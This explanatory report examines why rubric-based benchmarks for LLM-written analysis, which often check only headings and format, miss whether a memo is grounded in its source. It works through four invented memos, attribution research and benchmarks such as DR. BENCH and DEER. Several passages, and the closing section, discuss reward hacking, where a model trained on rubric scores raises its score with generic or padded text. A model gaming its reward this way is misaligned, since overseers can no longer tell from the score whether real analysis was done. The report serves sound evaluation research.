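# Why benchmarks that check only structural correctness miss grounding failures in LLM-generated analysis

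## How language models' written analysis is graded

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write long pieces of analysis, from investment memos to reviews of research papers. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to measure the quality of this writing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the responses, which allows anyone to compare models. A program can score a sum or a multiple-choice question by comparing the response with the right answer. A memo about a company's accounts has no single right answer, so the benchmark's creators have to decide what makes a memo good.

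Many benchmarks grade a memo partly by checking for the parts that a good memo usually has, such as a section on risks or a closing recommendation. A model can include every one of those parts without using the accounts it is supposed to analyze, and its memo will still score highly on a benchmark that checks only for the parts. In this report, a source is the document or data that an analysis is supposed to be about, and a critique is a text that assesses a source in separate comments.

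### From criteria to a score

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading a text, each describing one property the text should have. Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of their use with language models, sorts them by how finely they divide quality. Holistic rubrics produce one overall judgment. Analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, such as coherence and depth. Atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition, so the grader decides whether the text has the property, not how much of it.

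The grader is usually another language model, called the judge. The model under test receives a task and writes a response. A program then sends the judge a prompt containing the response and one criterion, and the judge returns a verdict. The program repeats this for every criterion and combines the verdicts into one number. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark for financial reports, uses a simple version in which the judge receives the user's query, the report and one criterion, and must answer "Yes" or "No" with no explanation. Other designs allow partial credit. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models that write research reports, the judge scores the response on each criterion with a whole number from 0 to 4, which the program divides by 4.

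The usual way to combine the verdicts is a weighted average. Suppose a rubric has K criteria. Criterion k has weight w_k, and its verdict v_k is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score S is then

$$S = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

The score runs from 0, when the text fails every criterion, to 1, when it passes them all. Some papers, including *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), use weights that add up to 1, so the weighted sum doesn't need to be divided by the total weight.

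Take a rubric with three criteria for a memo on a company's accounts, and a memo that meets two of them:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Weight × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains whether growth in sales turned into cash | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Names at least two risks | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ends with a recommendation | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The score is (0 + 3 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.5. With equal weights it would be 2/3, or about 0.67, so the score depends partly on how important the rubric writer considers each criterion. The score also doesn't show which criteria a memo met. A memo that explained the cash position but named no risks and recommended nothing would also score 0.5.

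Some graders have the judge combine the criteria into an overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods. In one, the judge rules on each criterion and a program computes the weighted average. In the other, the judge receives the whole rubric with its weights and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked somewhat better in the paper's training experiments, but it doesn't show which criteria the text lost marks on.

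### Why graders use rubrics

The alternative is to have experts read everything, which is slow and expensive. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written reports on listed companies with those of professional analysts, and grading one report took each annotator tens of hours. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), grading a financial modelling task took more than 2.5 hours of expert time on average. Experts are also hard to find. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, calls hiring raters who can judge long texts notoriously challenging.

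With a rubric, experts write the criteria once, and the judge can apply them to any number of responses. For example, *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests deep research agents, which are models that search the web over many steps and then write a report. The benchmark has 203 tasks and 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria, about 20 per task. (The paper calls each criterion a "rubric", which is a common usage.) Building it took more than 4,500 hours of human annotation, or roughly 22 hours per task. Twelve agents then ran three times each on every task, which produced about 7,300 runs and 145,000 verdicts, more than any team of experts could have graded by hand. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%.

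Detailed criteria also seem to improve the judge's scoring. When Krumdick and colleagues gave their judge only a coarse guide to scoring from 0 to 100, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.20. With the detailed rubric, the correlation rose to 0.62, although the judge still marked the models' work higher than the experts did. Wang and colleagues asked people to rank the reports of seven agents on 30 tasks, and the resulting ranking correlated with the benchmark's at 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good evidence that the benchmark can rank systems, but weaker evidence that its verdict on any single report is correct.

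### The same scores as training rewards

Rubric scores are now used to train models as well as to compare finished ones. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward responses more likely. A program can often compute the reward for mathematics and code by checking the answer, but it cannot do this for a memo or a medical explanation, so a rubric score serves as the reward. Gehrmann argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do essentially the same job, since both take a text and return a number for how good it is, even though researchers who work on one seldom cite those who work on the other.

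In an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a language model with access to a reference answer wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled each criterion by importance. The model in training then wrote 16 responses to the prompt, a judge scored them against the rubric, and training shifted the model towards the higher-scoring ones. In versions where a program averaged the criterion scores, an essential criterion counted 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on a single overall grade without a rubric. Because HealthBench also grades by rubric, some of that gain may reflect practice at being graded this way, but the model also improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of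 general criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The researchers think such criteria miss what the particular prompt requires.

The practice has since spread to report writing. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses its 0-to-4 verdicts as part of the reward for research agents, and the technical report on the language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reward for report generation in which a judge marks each requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) states that "rubrics are quietly becoming reward functions." A bad criterion does more harm in training than in a benchmark, where it misranks models, because it changes what the next model writes. It can also lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

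### What the judge receives

A verdict can only rest on what the judge has in front of it, and benchmarks differ a good deal on this point.

In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives only the task, the criterion and the output. *FinResearchBench II* and *LIFESEARCH* both work this way. The judge can still check facts if the criterion includes them. One criterion in *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, requires the response to calculate the book-to-bill ratio (new orders divided by revenue) of the defence company Lockheed Martin as approximately 1.16, with a 2% margin. Even without the company's filings, a judge can fail a response that gives 1.4. About 40% of the criteria in *LIFESEARCH* also specify a value, an event or a named document. But a criterion such as "discusses the main risks" contains no facts, so the judge has nothing to compare the discussion with.

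The second arrangement also gives the grader source material. Krumdick and colleagues gave their judge tools for searching the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings and for reading spreadsheets, so it could look up the figures a financial model should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* is more limited and attaches a piece of supporting evidence to each factual criterion. Haque and colleagues use a judge for "comprehensiveness", which is given a list of expected sections and told to use only what appears in the report, and a separate process that extracts the report's factual claims and checks each against the web page it cites. A report can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

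A judge may also receive a reference answer, which is a good response that an expert or a stronger model wrote in advance. Grading without a reference has improved a great deal but still trails grading with one, according to Gehrmann. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, leaves the reference out by default. References cost money to write, and a critique that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, since two good memos on the same accounts may raise different points. A reference also can't replace the source, because it contains only what its writer chose to mention.

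### Structural checks, grounded text and generic text

A judge can apply some criteria without consulting the source, even when it is provided. One kind is the structural check, a test of sections, headings, format or length. *FinDeepResearch* (2025), a benchmark for company analysis, requires every report to have the same 6 sections and 18 subsections, and a test for that structure would be a structural check. Most rubrics mix such checks with other criteria. Among the 32 criteria of *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), one requires a statement that the report is for decision support and does not approve any credit, which a model could paste into any report. Another requires a comparison of the company's profitability with industry figures supplied with the task, which can't be done without the data.

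A text is grounded when it rests on identifiable content in its source, such as a figure, claim or passage. It is generic when it would apply about equally well to many similar sources. Rubric writers sometimes penalise generic text directly. In the investment-memo part of one *FrontierFinance* rubric, a business overview that "could apply to any company in the same industry" earns 5 points out of 40.

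### One company and four memos

An invented example makes these differences easier to see. A company publishes its accounts for the year, in millions:

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40.0 | 46.0 | +15% |
| Receivables at year end | 5.0 | 9.0 | +80% |
| Operating cash flow | 6.0 | 1.5 | −75% |

Receivables are money customers owe for sales the company has already counted as revenue. Operating cash flow is the cash the ordinary business brings in after paying its running costs. In the text accompanying the accounts, management calls the year's growth "cash-generative".

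Four models each write a memo on these accounts. The memos all have the same headings (Summary, Strengths, Risks and Recommendations), so all four pass a check for those headings.

Memo A gives the company generic advice to watch its working capital, diversify its customer base and keep investing in growth. It mentions no figure from the accounts.

Memo B correctly repeats the figures for revenue (46.0m), receivables (9.0m) and operating cash flow (1.5m), but draws no conclusions from them.

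According to Memo C, receivables rose 8%. The line item is real and it did rise, but by 80%.

Memo D notes that receivables rose 80% while revenue rose 15%, and calculates how long customers take to pay. Dividing year-end receivables by revenue and multiplying by 365 gives about 46 days last year (5.0 / 40.0 × 365) and about 71 days this year (9.0 / 46.0 × 365). The memo then disputes management's description of the growth as cash-generative, because revenue rose by 6.0m while cash from operations fell by 4.5m.

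## How grounding differs from specificity, correctness and usefulness

Memos A, B and C are all poor, but for different reasons. Distinguishing their failures requires four properties, which are easiest to define for a single comment.

A comment is grounded only if it rests on identifiable content in the source and the source supports what it says about that content. For example, a comment that cites a real line of the accounts but misstates what the line shows is not grounded.

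A comment is specific if it makes clear which part of the source it refers to and what is wrong with that part. Someone who has never seen the source, or a judge that receives only the critique, can usually tell whether a comment is specific but not whether it is grounded.

A comment is correct if what it states is true of the world. For the memos, that means true of the company itself, including its actual sales and bank balance, which the published accounts may misstate.

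A comment is useful if it helps a particular reader do something better, such as decide on a loan or revise a draft. The same comment can help one reader and be worthless to another.

Research on peer review makes similar distinctions, though not always in the same terms. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) separately measure how much information a review contains, whether the paper's authors could act on it, and whether the reviewer links each judgment to the paper or to earlier work. They call the last grounding, but their measure checks only whether the link exists. Memo C would pass because it clearly refers to receivables.

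To compare the memos, assume that the accounts are accurate and that the reader is a lender who already has them. Suppose also that Memo C goes on to criticize the company for being too strict about customer credit, on the grounds that receivables grew by only 8% while revenue grew by 15%.

| Memo | Grounded | Specific | Correct | Useful to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general advice | No | No | Yes, as general advice | Slightly, as a reminder |
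| B: figures repeated | Yes | No | Yes | No, the lender has the figures |
| C: receivables "rose 8%" | No | Yes | No | No, it points the wrong way |
| D: receivables and cash compared with revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the four properties can occur alone. Memo C is specific but not grounded, correct or useful. "Fast growth can use up cash" is correct, but it fits any company and the lender already knows it. A comment can be only grounded if we drop the assumption that the accounts are accurate. If the company had invented 3.0m of its sales, a memo stating that revenue was 46.0m would match the accounts but be false, and it would identify no problem and help nobody. "Growing companies always run out of cash" is false and generic, but it could still be useful if it led a lender to check the cash flow figures, where operating cash flow has fallen by 75%.

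Such pure cases are rare. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that their measures of review quality were correlated, though each captured something the others didn't. Measuring one property therefore gives a little information about the others, but not enough to assume they hold.

### Faithful to the source or true of the world

The most careful definition of support by a source comes from research on attribution, the study of whether a generated statement follows from a document the system has identified. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement s attributable to P, the parts of the source that are supposed to support it, if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s."

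A statement has to be clear before anyone can test it. If a chatbot answers a question about the musician George Harrison's first solo album with "he was 25 years old", the statement to test is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues therefore have annotators first read the text without the source and decide whether they can understand it, because a reader who has the source tends to fill in what the text left unclear. The annotators then see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the text. A source paragraph that says Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album came out in November 1968 supports the statement, although it never gives his age.

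By design, the test does not check whether the source is correct. Rashkin and colleagues treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to other measures. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) applies this separation even to deliberately false sources. Models had to turn short factual records into sentences, and some of the records were false on purpose. The judge was told to treat every record as true, even one with a time span running from 2000 to 1900, and never to mark a text down for being implausible, so a model that corrected an error would have lost marks for faithfulness.

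Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, collected judgments of both faithfulness and correctness for the same answers to search queries. One annotator compared each sentence with the supporting documents, and another then checked whether it was true, using web searches and reference works. All four combinations can occur. A sentence can be faithful but incorrect, for instance, when a document is out of date. The researchers handle usefulness separately, with its own model. In their opening example, a system is asked when George Orwell wrote *1984*. Its document gives 1949 as the publication date, and it answers that he wrote the book in 1949, when he wrote it in 1948. Ma and colleagues blame too much reliance on the document. However, the answer also fails the attribution test, since a publication date doesn't show when an author wrote the book, so the example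 doesn't clearly separate faithfulness from correctness.

Rashkin and colleagues developed this standard for summaries, descriptions of tables and answers to questions, and it needs adjusting for critiques. Unlike a summary, a critique often has to disagree with its source. "According to the accounts, the growth was not cash-generative" fails the test because management wrote the opposite, yet this is Memo D's best point. The test should therefore apply to the facts a critique relies on, such as the fall in operating cash flow from 6.0m to 1.5m. Whether those facts justify the verdict is a separate question.

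The other adjustment is to require that a critique make supported claims as well as avoid unsupported ones, because some text states no facts. The attribution definition covers only declarative statements and leaves how to treat questions for later work. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), an annotation scheme for borderline cases, has a class for sentences without factual content, such as an offer to tell the reader more. It also separates invented content from content that general knowledge supports but the document doesn't. Most of Memo A is advice, which makes no claim about the company, and general knowledge would support the rest. A checker that counts invented or contradicted statements would find none and give Memo A a perfect score for faithfulness.

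### Five hard cases

A precise comment that rests on a misread number, like Memo C's, is specific but not grounded. Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators that a text that changes even slight details of the source is not fully attributable. This strictness makes sense for a critique, because the error reverses the conclusion: at 8% receivables grew more slowly than revenue, and at 80% they grew more than five times as fast. Memo D's rounding of 71.4 days to 71, by contrast, doesn't affect its conclusion. Misreadings are still worth recording separately from generic text, because Memo C's comment can be checked and corrected against one line of the accounts, while Memo A contains no specific claim to correct.

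"Receivables nearly doubled" is grounded even though it contains no figure. Receivables rose from 5.0m to 9.0m, or 1.8 times the earlier amount, and most readers would accept "nearly doubled" for that. Rashkin and colleagues allow this sort of inference. In one of their examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement being tested is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a total that doesn't appear in the source. A program that looked for figures copied from the source would wrongly reject both statements. Few readers would accept "nearly doubled" for a rise from 5.0m to 7.0m, but the limits of a paraphrase are a matter of judgment, which is why the attribution test refers to a level of confidence.

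Suppose a memo says, "Revenue was 46.0m, so the company should replace its finance director," and the revenue figure is correct. The statement about revenue is attributable, but the recommendation isn't grounded, because the case for replacing the director would be just as strong without the figure. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the assumption that connects evidence to a claim a warrant, and no plausible warrant connects this figure to the recommendation.

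Grounding is harder to measure than to define. An earlier metric for peer reviews counted a claim as supported whenever the reviewer offered any evidence for it. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) had one language model write out the missing warrant, the unstated reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and another rate its plausibility from 1 to 4. On 50 reviews, the new measure had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of how well the reviewer had backed up the claims, compared with 0.45 for the earlier metric. But replacing the plausibility ratings with random numbers gave 0.68, so this result is little evidence that the model could tell good warrants from bad ones. On a second set of 509 reviews, the real ratings did better than random ones, at 0.18 against 0.09, though both correlations are weak.

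A comment about something the source omits has no passage to point to. Suppose a paper concludes that a drug relieves headaches because patients felt better after taking it, and a reviewer objects that the study had no control group of similar patients who didn't take the drug. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) links reviewers' criticisms to the claims they dispute, but leaves key omissions out of its dataset. A definition of grounding should cover them, because omissions are often the most serious faults a source has. An objection about an omission should count as grounded if it names the claim that needs the missing item and the item really is missing. In this example, the reviewer would need to name the claim that the drug caused the improvement, which fails for lack of a comparison. The bare remark "there is no control group" doesn't qualify even when it is true, because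 it would fit every uncontrolled study equally well and isn't tied to any claim in this paper. Checking an omission also requires the whole source, so a judge that sees only excerpts can't do it.

The remaining case is true advice that fits every company. Memo A recommends watching working capital, the money tied up in day-to-day business, which includes receivables. This company's problem does lie there, but the advice is not grounded, because it would read the same if customers had all paid on time. It was right about this company by luck, which the table would count as correct, or perhaps useful.

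### Why satisfied readers are a poor test

A classroom experiment from the 1940s shows why asking readers whether a critique seems accurate and helpful can fail to catch generic text.

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave a personality test to the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. A week later, each student received a personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Before learning that the sketches were identical, the students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings averaged about 4.3, and only five students gave less than 4. On average, students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves.

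Most of the statements do apply to most people, so the students weren't wrong to say they fit. Their mistake was to treat the fit as evidence that the test worked. Forer calls such statements universally valid and compares them to the observation that an animal has two eyes, which doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. Each student could compare the sketch with themselves but not with the other students' sketches. A company owner who reads Memo A has the same problem, because the memo fits and the owner never sees the identical memo that a competitor received.

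Psychologists have repeated the experiment many times, and the result is now called the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed this work in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* and confirmed the basic finding, but several of the results they collected limit its implications. Most importantly, people's answers depended on the question. When researchers asked directly whether a sketch described the person as a unique individual, people could tell that it didn't. In one study, they rated generic sketches as more accurate than real test results, but less individual. So readers can recognize generic text when asked whether it is specific to them, but asking whether it is accurate doesn't test this.

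Expertise helped in some studies. Clinical psychology students found a real profile more informative than a generic one, while first-year students saw no difference. But in another study, personnel managers accepted generic sketches as readily as college students did. People also accept flattering descriptions more easily than unflattering ones, which suggests the effect could be weaker for critiques, which are mostly negative. Most of the subjects were university students judging descriptions of themselves, which is a different task from judging a critique of a document. The experiments therefore give reason to suspect that readers of critiques can be fooled, but they don't show how often it happens.

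A randomized trial at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, provides evidence closer to critiques. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, raising their average length from 268 words to 755 without adding substance. They asked 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. They also scored higher for how well the reviewer had supported the evaluations, even though the padding added no support. In a separate analysis, paper authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their papers 1.4 points lower than those that recommended acceptance.

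Signs of grounding can sway readers in a similar way. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 public votes on pairs of answers from models that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win, and the association was almost as strong for citations irrelevant to the claim (coefficient 0.273) as for those that supported it (0.285). This is a correlation, so the citations may not have caused the preference. But in *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, supporting citations were associated with more votes (0.155) and irrelevant or contradicting ones with fewer (−0.154). Readers who know the field, and perhaps check the references, seem to be much better at noticing bad support.

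Forer also concluded that an overall rating misleads more than ratings of individual statements. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) reports similar evidence from summaries. Benchmarks for faithfulness usually count a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, but they ask annotators for a single verdict on the whole text. In the study, five language models checked the summaries in four such benchmarks sentence by sentence. In two benchmarks, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence scores more closely than the strict rule with all five models. In the other two, this held for three of the five. Annotators had also called some summaries faithful although all five models objected to some sentence. A manual check of small samples (10 to 28 sentences per benchmark) confirmed 50% to 89% of these objections. Annotators apparently overlook a few bad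 sentences in a mostly good text. They might likewise accept a critique with nine sound remarks and one invented figure.

### What generic advice is worth

Generic advice can still be useful. Many faults are common, and a checklist reminds people to look for them. It can be especially good at catching omissions, because a reader who follows the source closely may never think about what is missing. A reviewer who checks every medical paper for a control group will find some real problems, and a first-time business owner may learn something from Memo A that a lender already knows.

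Suppose a lender is reviewing 100 growing companies, 30 of which have trouble collecting money from customers. If the lender received Memo A for all 100, its advice to watch working capital would suit those 30. A lender who followed the advice might find all 30 problems, but only by examining every company's receivables, because the memo is the same for all 100. The memo is useful in the same way as a checklist, which someone could write once and reuse without a model reading any accounts.

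A score that rewards such advice therefore doesn't measure whether this company has the fault or how serious it is. It also can't distinguish a model that analyzed the accounts from one that never opened them. Forer held that the predictions of personality tests should "differentiate among a number of clients." Memo D meets the equivalent standard for companies, because its claims about receivables and cash would be false of most other businesses. Researchers can plant known errors in a source to test whether comments of that kind also catch more real faults than a good checklist.

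## Why format checks and checklists miss absent grounding

All four memos have the same four headings, so a benchmark that gives one point per heading scores each 4 out of 4, even though only Memo D analyzes the accounts. A longer list of headings wouldn't help, because the grade would still depend only on which headings are present.

### A grade that ignores the source

A grader assigns the grade g(y) to a critique y of a source x. The first of the argument's two premises is that this grade depends only on y, because the grader has only the critique and a fixed list of criteria.

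Second, grounding depends on both x and y. Suppose another company's revenue rose from 30.0m to 31.0m, its receivables fell from 4.0m to 3.8m and its operating cash flow rose from 3.0m to 3.4m. If someone filed Memo D with this company's accounts by mistake, the memo's figures would be wrong and its main criticism false. The same text is grounded in the first company's accounts but not in the second's.

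Write x′ for the second company's accounts and S for the grade of a critique paired with a source. Then

$$S(x, y) = g(y) = S(x', y)$$

Memo D scores 4 out of 4 with either set of accounts, so no pass mark can accept it with one set and reject it with the other. Randomly reassigning a benchmark's n memos among its n companies also leaves the average grade unchanged, because each memo keeps its grade.

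The argument doesn't cover every grade that a judge gives without seeing the source. When a criterion includes facts from the source, like the Lockheed Martin ratio in *Xpertbench*, the grade depends on the source, but only on the parts that the rubric writer put in the rubric. A judge may also draw on training data about a famous company, though not about unpublished accounts.

Giving the judge the source doesn't change the result of structural checks, because the judge can settle them from the memo alone. The first premise can therefore hold for some of a benchmark's criteria and not for others.

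Finally, the argument compares one critique across two sources. It doesn't rule out a grader that prefers Memo D to Memo A because D is more specific, but such a grader would prefer Memo C to Memo A for the same reason.

### Structure as a sign of quality

Headings could still be useful evidence of careful work if careful analysts are more likely to include them. Suppose 100 analysts each write a memo, and 60 of them work carefully. If 90% of the careful analysts and 30% of the careless ones include all four sections, then 54 memos from careful analysts and 12 from careless ones pass the check. A memo that passes has an 82% chance (54/66) of coming from a careful analyst, compared with 60% before the check.

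This works only while careless analysts leave sections out. Once they learn that sections earn marks, they can add them with almost no effort. If all 100 memos pass, the chance that a passing memo is careful falls back to 60%, and the check is useless even though its wording hasn't changed.

Language models seem to be close to that point already. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems on 50 report-writing tasks, with scores out of 10. For format and style, the eight systems without web search averaged 7.8 and the eight with it averaged 7.3. For information integrity, which covers whether a report's claims and citations hold up against the pages it cites, the systems without search averaged 1.7 and those with it averaged 6.1. A model that can't search struggles to cite real pages, so a low integrity score doesn't prove that its claims were false. But judging by format alone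 would slightly favor the reports with much weaker sourcing.

Systems that struggle with facts can also score well on more demanding rubrics, a pattern that Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) call an "illusion of competence" in *ICBCBench*. They had 19 systems write financial reports and separately answer questions with verifiable answers. Experts helped write a rubric for each report, so the grades covered much more than format. On the English tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.6 out of 100 on the rubrics but answered only 25% of the questions correctly. Tongyi DeepResearch, a smaller open model, scored 58.4 on the rubrics and answered one of the 40 questions correctly.

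The size of these gaps is partly a result of the design, since the question writers had to make a question harder if more than one of three test models could solve it, so the systems' rankings are more informative. Across the 19 systems, the published English scores for reports and questions correlate at about 0.39. Systems with better-graded reports tended to answer more questions correctly, but there were large exceptions. MiroThinker, a research agent, tied for the most correct answers but came 14th for its reports, while Kimi K2.5 came 5th for its reports with 17.5% of its answers correct. Since the reports and questions were different tasks, the comparison doesn't show how many errors the reports contained.

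Training can further weaken the link between structure and quality. In reinforcement learning, responses to the same prompt that receive the same score are reinforced equally. If the reward counts only headings, training reinforces a response like Memo A as much as one like Memo D. Reading the accounts neither lowers nor raises the model's reward, and generic text is usually easier to write.

### Requiring figures

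Adding a criterion meant to require reading the accounts, such as "cites at least three figures", excludes Memo A, the most obviously generic memo. Memo B is useless to the lender but still passes with its three copied figures. Memo C is wrong but also passes if it mentions revenue of 46.0m alongside its growth rates of 8% and 15%.

Memo A's author could also pass by adding three invented numbers. A judge without the accounts couldn't tell that the numbers were invented, so this criterion, like the one for headings, doesn't check whether the memo is based on the accounts.

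Requiring the figures to match the accounts would be an improvement, because the grader would have to consult the accounts. Memo C would fail because its 8% does not match, but Memo B would still pass. A further criterion could require the memo to compare two figures, but Memo C would meet it despite getting the comparison between receivables growth and revenue growth backwards. The criterion would separate Memo D from the others only if it specified what the comparison should show, and someone would have to read these particular accounts to write it.

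### What one report benchmark checks

*DR. BENCH* (2025) combines these kinds of criteria. It sets 214 tasks for deep research agents and grades each report with two rubrics, each of which supplies half of the quality score. One rubric is specific to the task. The other applies to all reports, whatever their subject, and has 48 yes-or-no criteria worth a total of 73 points.

The 48 general criteria differ in what a grader would need to answer them properly:

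| What the grader needs | Criteria | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 36 | 51 | Has an introduction, body and conclusion; uses headings; keeps a formal tone |
| Knowledge of the subject | 6 | 10 | Covers all key aspects of the topic; offers a unique perspective |
| The cited sources or the data | 6 | 12 | Avoids fabricated references; interprets data appropriately |

A reader without access to the sources could therefore judge three-quarters of the criteria, which carry 70% of the points. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, one of the 36 criteria is citing authoritative journals, which a reader can check in the reference list without knowing whether the articles exist. Moving that criterion and five other borderline ones out of the first row would leave 30 criteria and 40 points, still more than half of the total.

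The judge scores all 48 criteria without the sources. Its prompt contains the report and one criterion, and it can't open the cited pages. It can check for fabricated references only by whether they look real or whether it recognizes them. People who rechecked about 35% of the judge's scores agreed with 99.3% of them. This is good evidence that the judge applies the criteria much as people do, but it provides little evidence about grounding because most of the criteria don't concern it.

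A report that met the 36 criteria in the first row and earned no other credit would have a quality score of 0.5 × 51/73, or about 0.35 out of 1. The lowest score among the 13 systems tested was 0.40, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A well-organized report with none of the content its task required could therefore score close to the weakest system tested.

The task-specific rubrics in *DR. BENCH* would catch some of this because they often contain facts. In a task about the internet protocol QUIC, one criterion requires the report to correctly describe which congestion control method a particular standard specifies, so a report on the wrong protocol would fail it. Other criteria name only a topic. For example, one criterion in a task on the COVID-19 pandemic requires a comparison of international cooperation with cooperation in earlier health crises, and a report can meet it with false comparisons.

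The final score also multiplies quality by a measure of topical focus and a bonus for trusted sources. The focus measure looks for five terms that an expert chose for the task, so it would penalize a report that avoided the subject, but not one that used the right terms in false statements. The bonus compares the web addresses in the report with an expert's list, but doesn't check whether the pages support the report's claims. It could raise a score by up to 20%, but each system's average bonus was between 0.3% and 3.8%.

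### What expert guidance and claim verification add

Han and colleagues' *DEER* also starts from a fixed rubric, applying the same 101 items to every report. These items cover completeness, reasoning and writing quality, among other things. *DEER* then adds two components that depend on the task or report.

One approach is expert guidance. For each task, a domain expert lists the points an adequate report must contain, and a second expert reviews the list. The judge receives this list with the report and the rubric. An expert who had read our company's accounts might write that a memo should point out that receivables grew by 80% while revenue grew by 15%.

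The other component verifies claims. A language model splits the report into individual claims and picks out those that outside evidence could confirm. It then finds the citation for each claim, retrieves the cited page and checks whether the page supports the claim.

Many sentences rely on a citation that appears earlier in the text. In one of the paper's examples, a report cites a source for solar cells that exceeded 45% efficiency. The next sentence attributes the improvement to layering different materials but has no citation, so the system traces it to the previous sentence and checks it against the same source. Another sentence says the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, and the system finds no source for it anywhere in the report. It can't verify that claim, but a separate measure records how many of the claims that need evidence have any.

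Tracing claims back this way matters because a check limited to cited sentences would miss an invented claim with no citation. Han and colleagues compared the claim checks of nine other benchmarks and found that only two fully covered claims without explicit citations.

The four memos show how the two components differ. Here the accounts take the place of the cited pages:

| Check | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Memo D |
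|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the four headings | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cites at least three figures | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Figures match the accounts (claim verification) | Nothing to check | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Says receivables grew 80% against 15% for revenue (expert guidance) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Claim verification catches Memo C's misreading, but not the lack of analysis in Memos A and B. *DEER* partly addresses this gap by separately scoring the number of claims and citations in a report, but Memo B would score well on those too.

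The guidance separates Memo D from the others, but it covers only what the expert expected. If a fifth memo identified a different problem, such as an unexplained fall in the money set aside for bad debts, it would receive no credit under this item. The guidance also requires an expert for every new source, which removes some of the savings that made rubrics attractive.

The best evidence for expert guidance comes from a comparison with human graders. Domain experts rated 45 reports, with two ratings per report, and five language models graded the same reports under increasingly detailed instructions:

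| Instructions to the judge | Correlation with experts | Agreement on which of two reports is better |
|---|---|---|
| Grade overall quality | 0.63 | 68% |
| Add general dimensions | 0.66 | 77% |
| Add the detailed rubric items | 0.64 | 76% |
| Add expert guidance for the task | 0.73 | 84% |

Telling the judges what this report should contain improved their agreement with the experts, but splitting the general dimensions into detailed items didn't. The sample is small, and the drop from 0.66 to 0.64 could easily be chance, but the result fits the argument about source-blind grades, in that more detail helps when it adds information about the task.

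A report can look more complete than it is. In an example from the conference slides for *DEER*, an item on whether the required elements were included and explained scored 4.8 out of 10, while an item on whether the major requirements were sufficiently developed scored 2.3.

Claim verification costs more than a format check and also makes mistakes. In tests against expert labels, the version the researchers adopted found about 91% of the claims in a report. Its verdicts on whether sources supported claims had an F1 score of 87, where 100 means no false alarms and no missed cases. The full evaluation costs between $0.50 and $1.00 per report, which is cheap for a benchmark but adds up in training, where a judge may score hundreds of thousands of responses.

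### Training a model on a checklist

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains against a checklist. They wanted to separate two ways a rubric score can rise without better answers. The judge may give credit for criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure.

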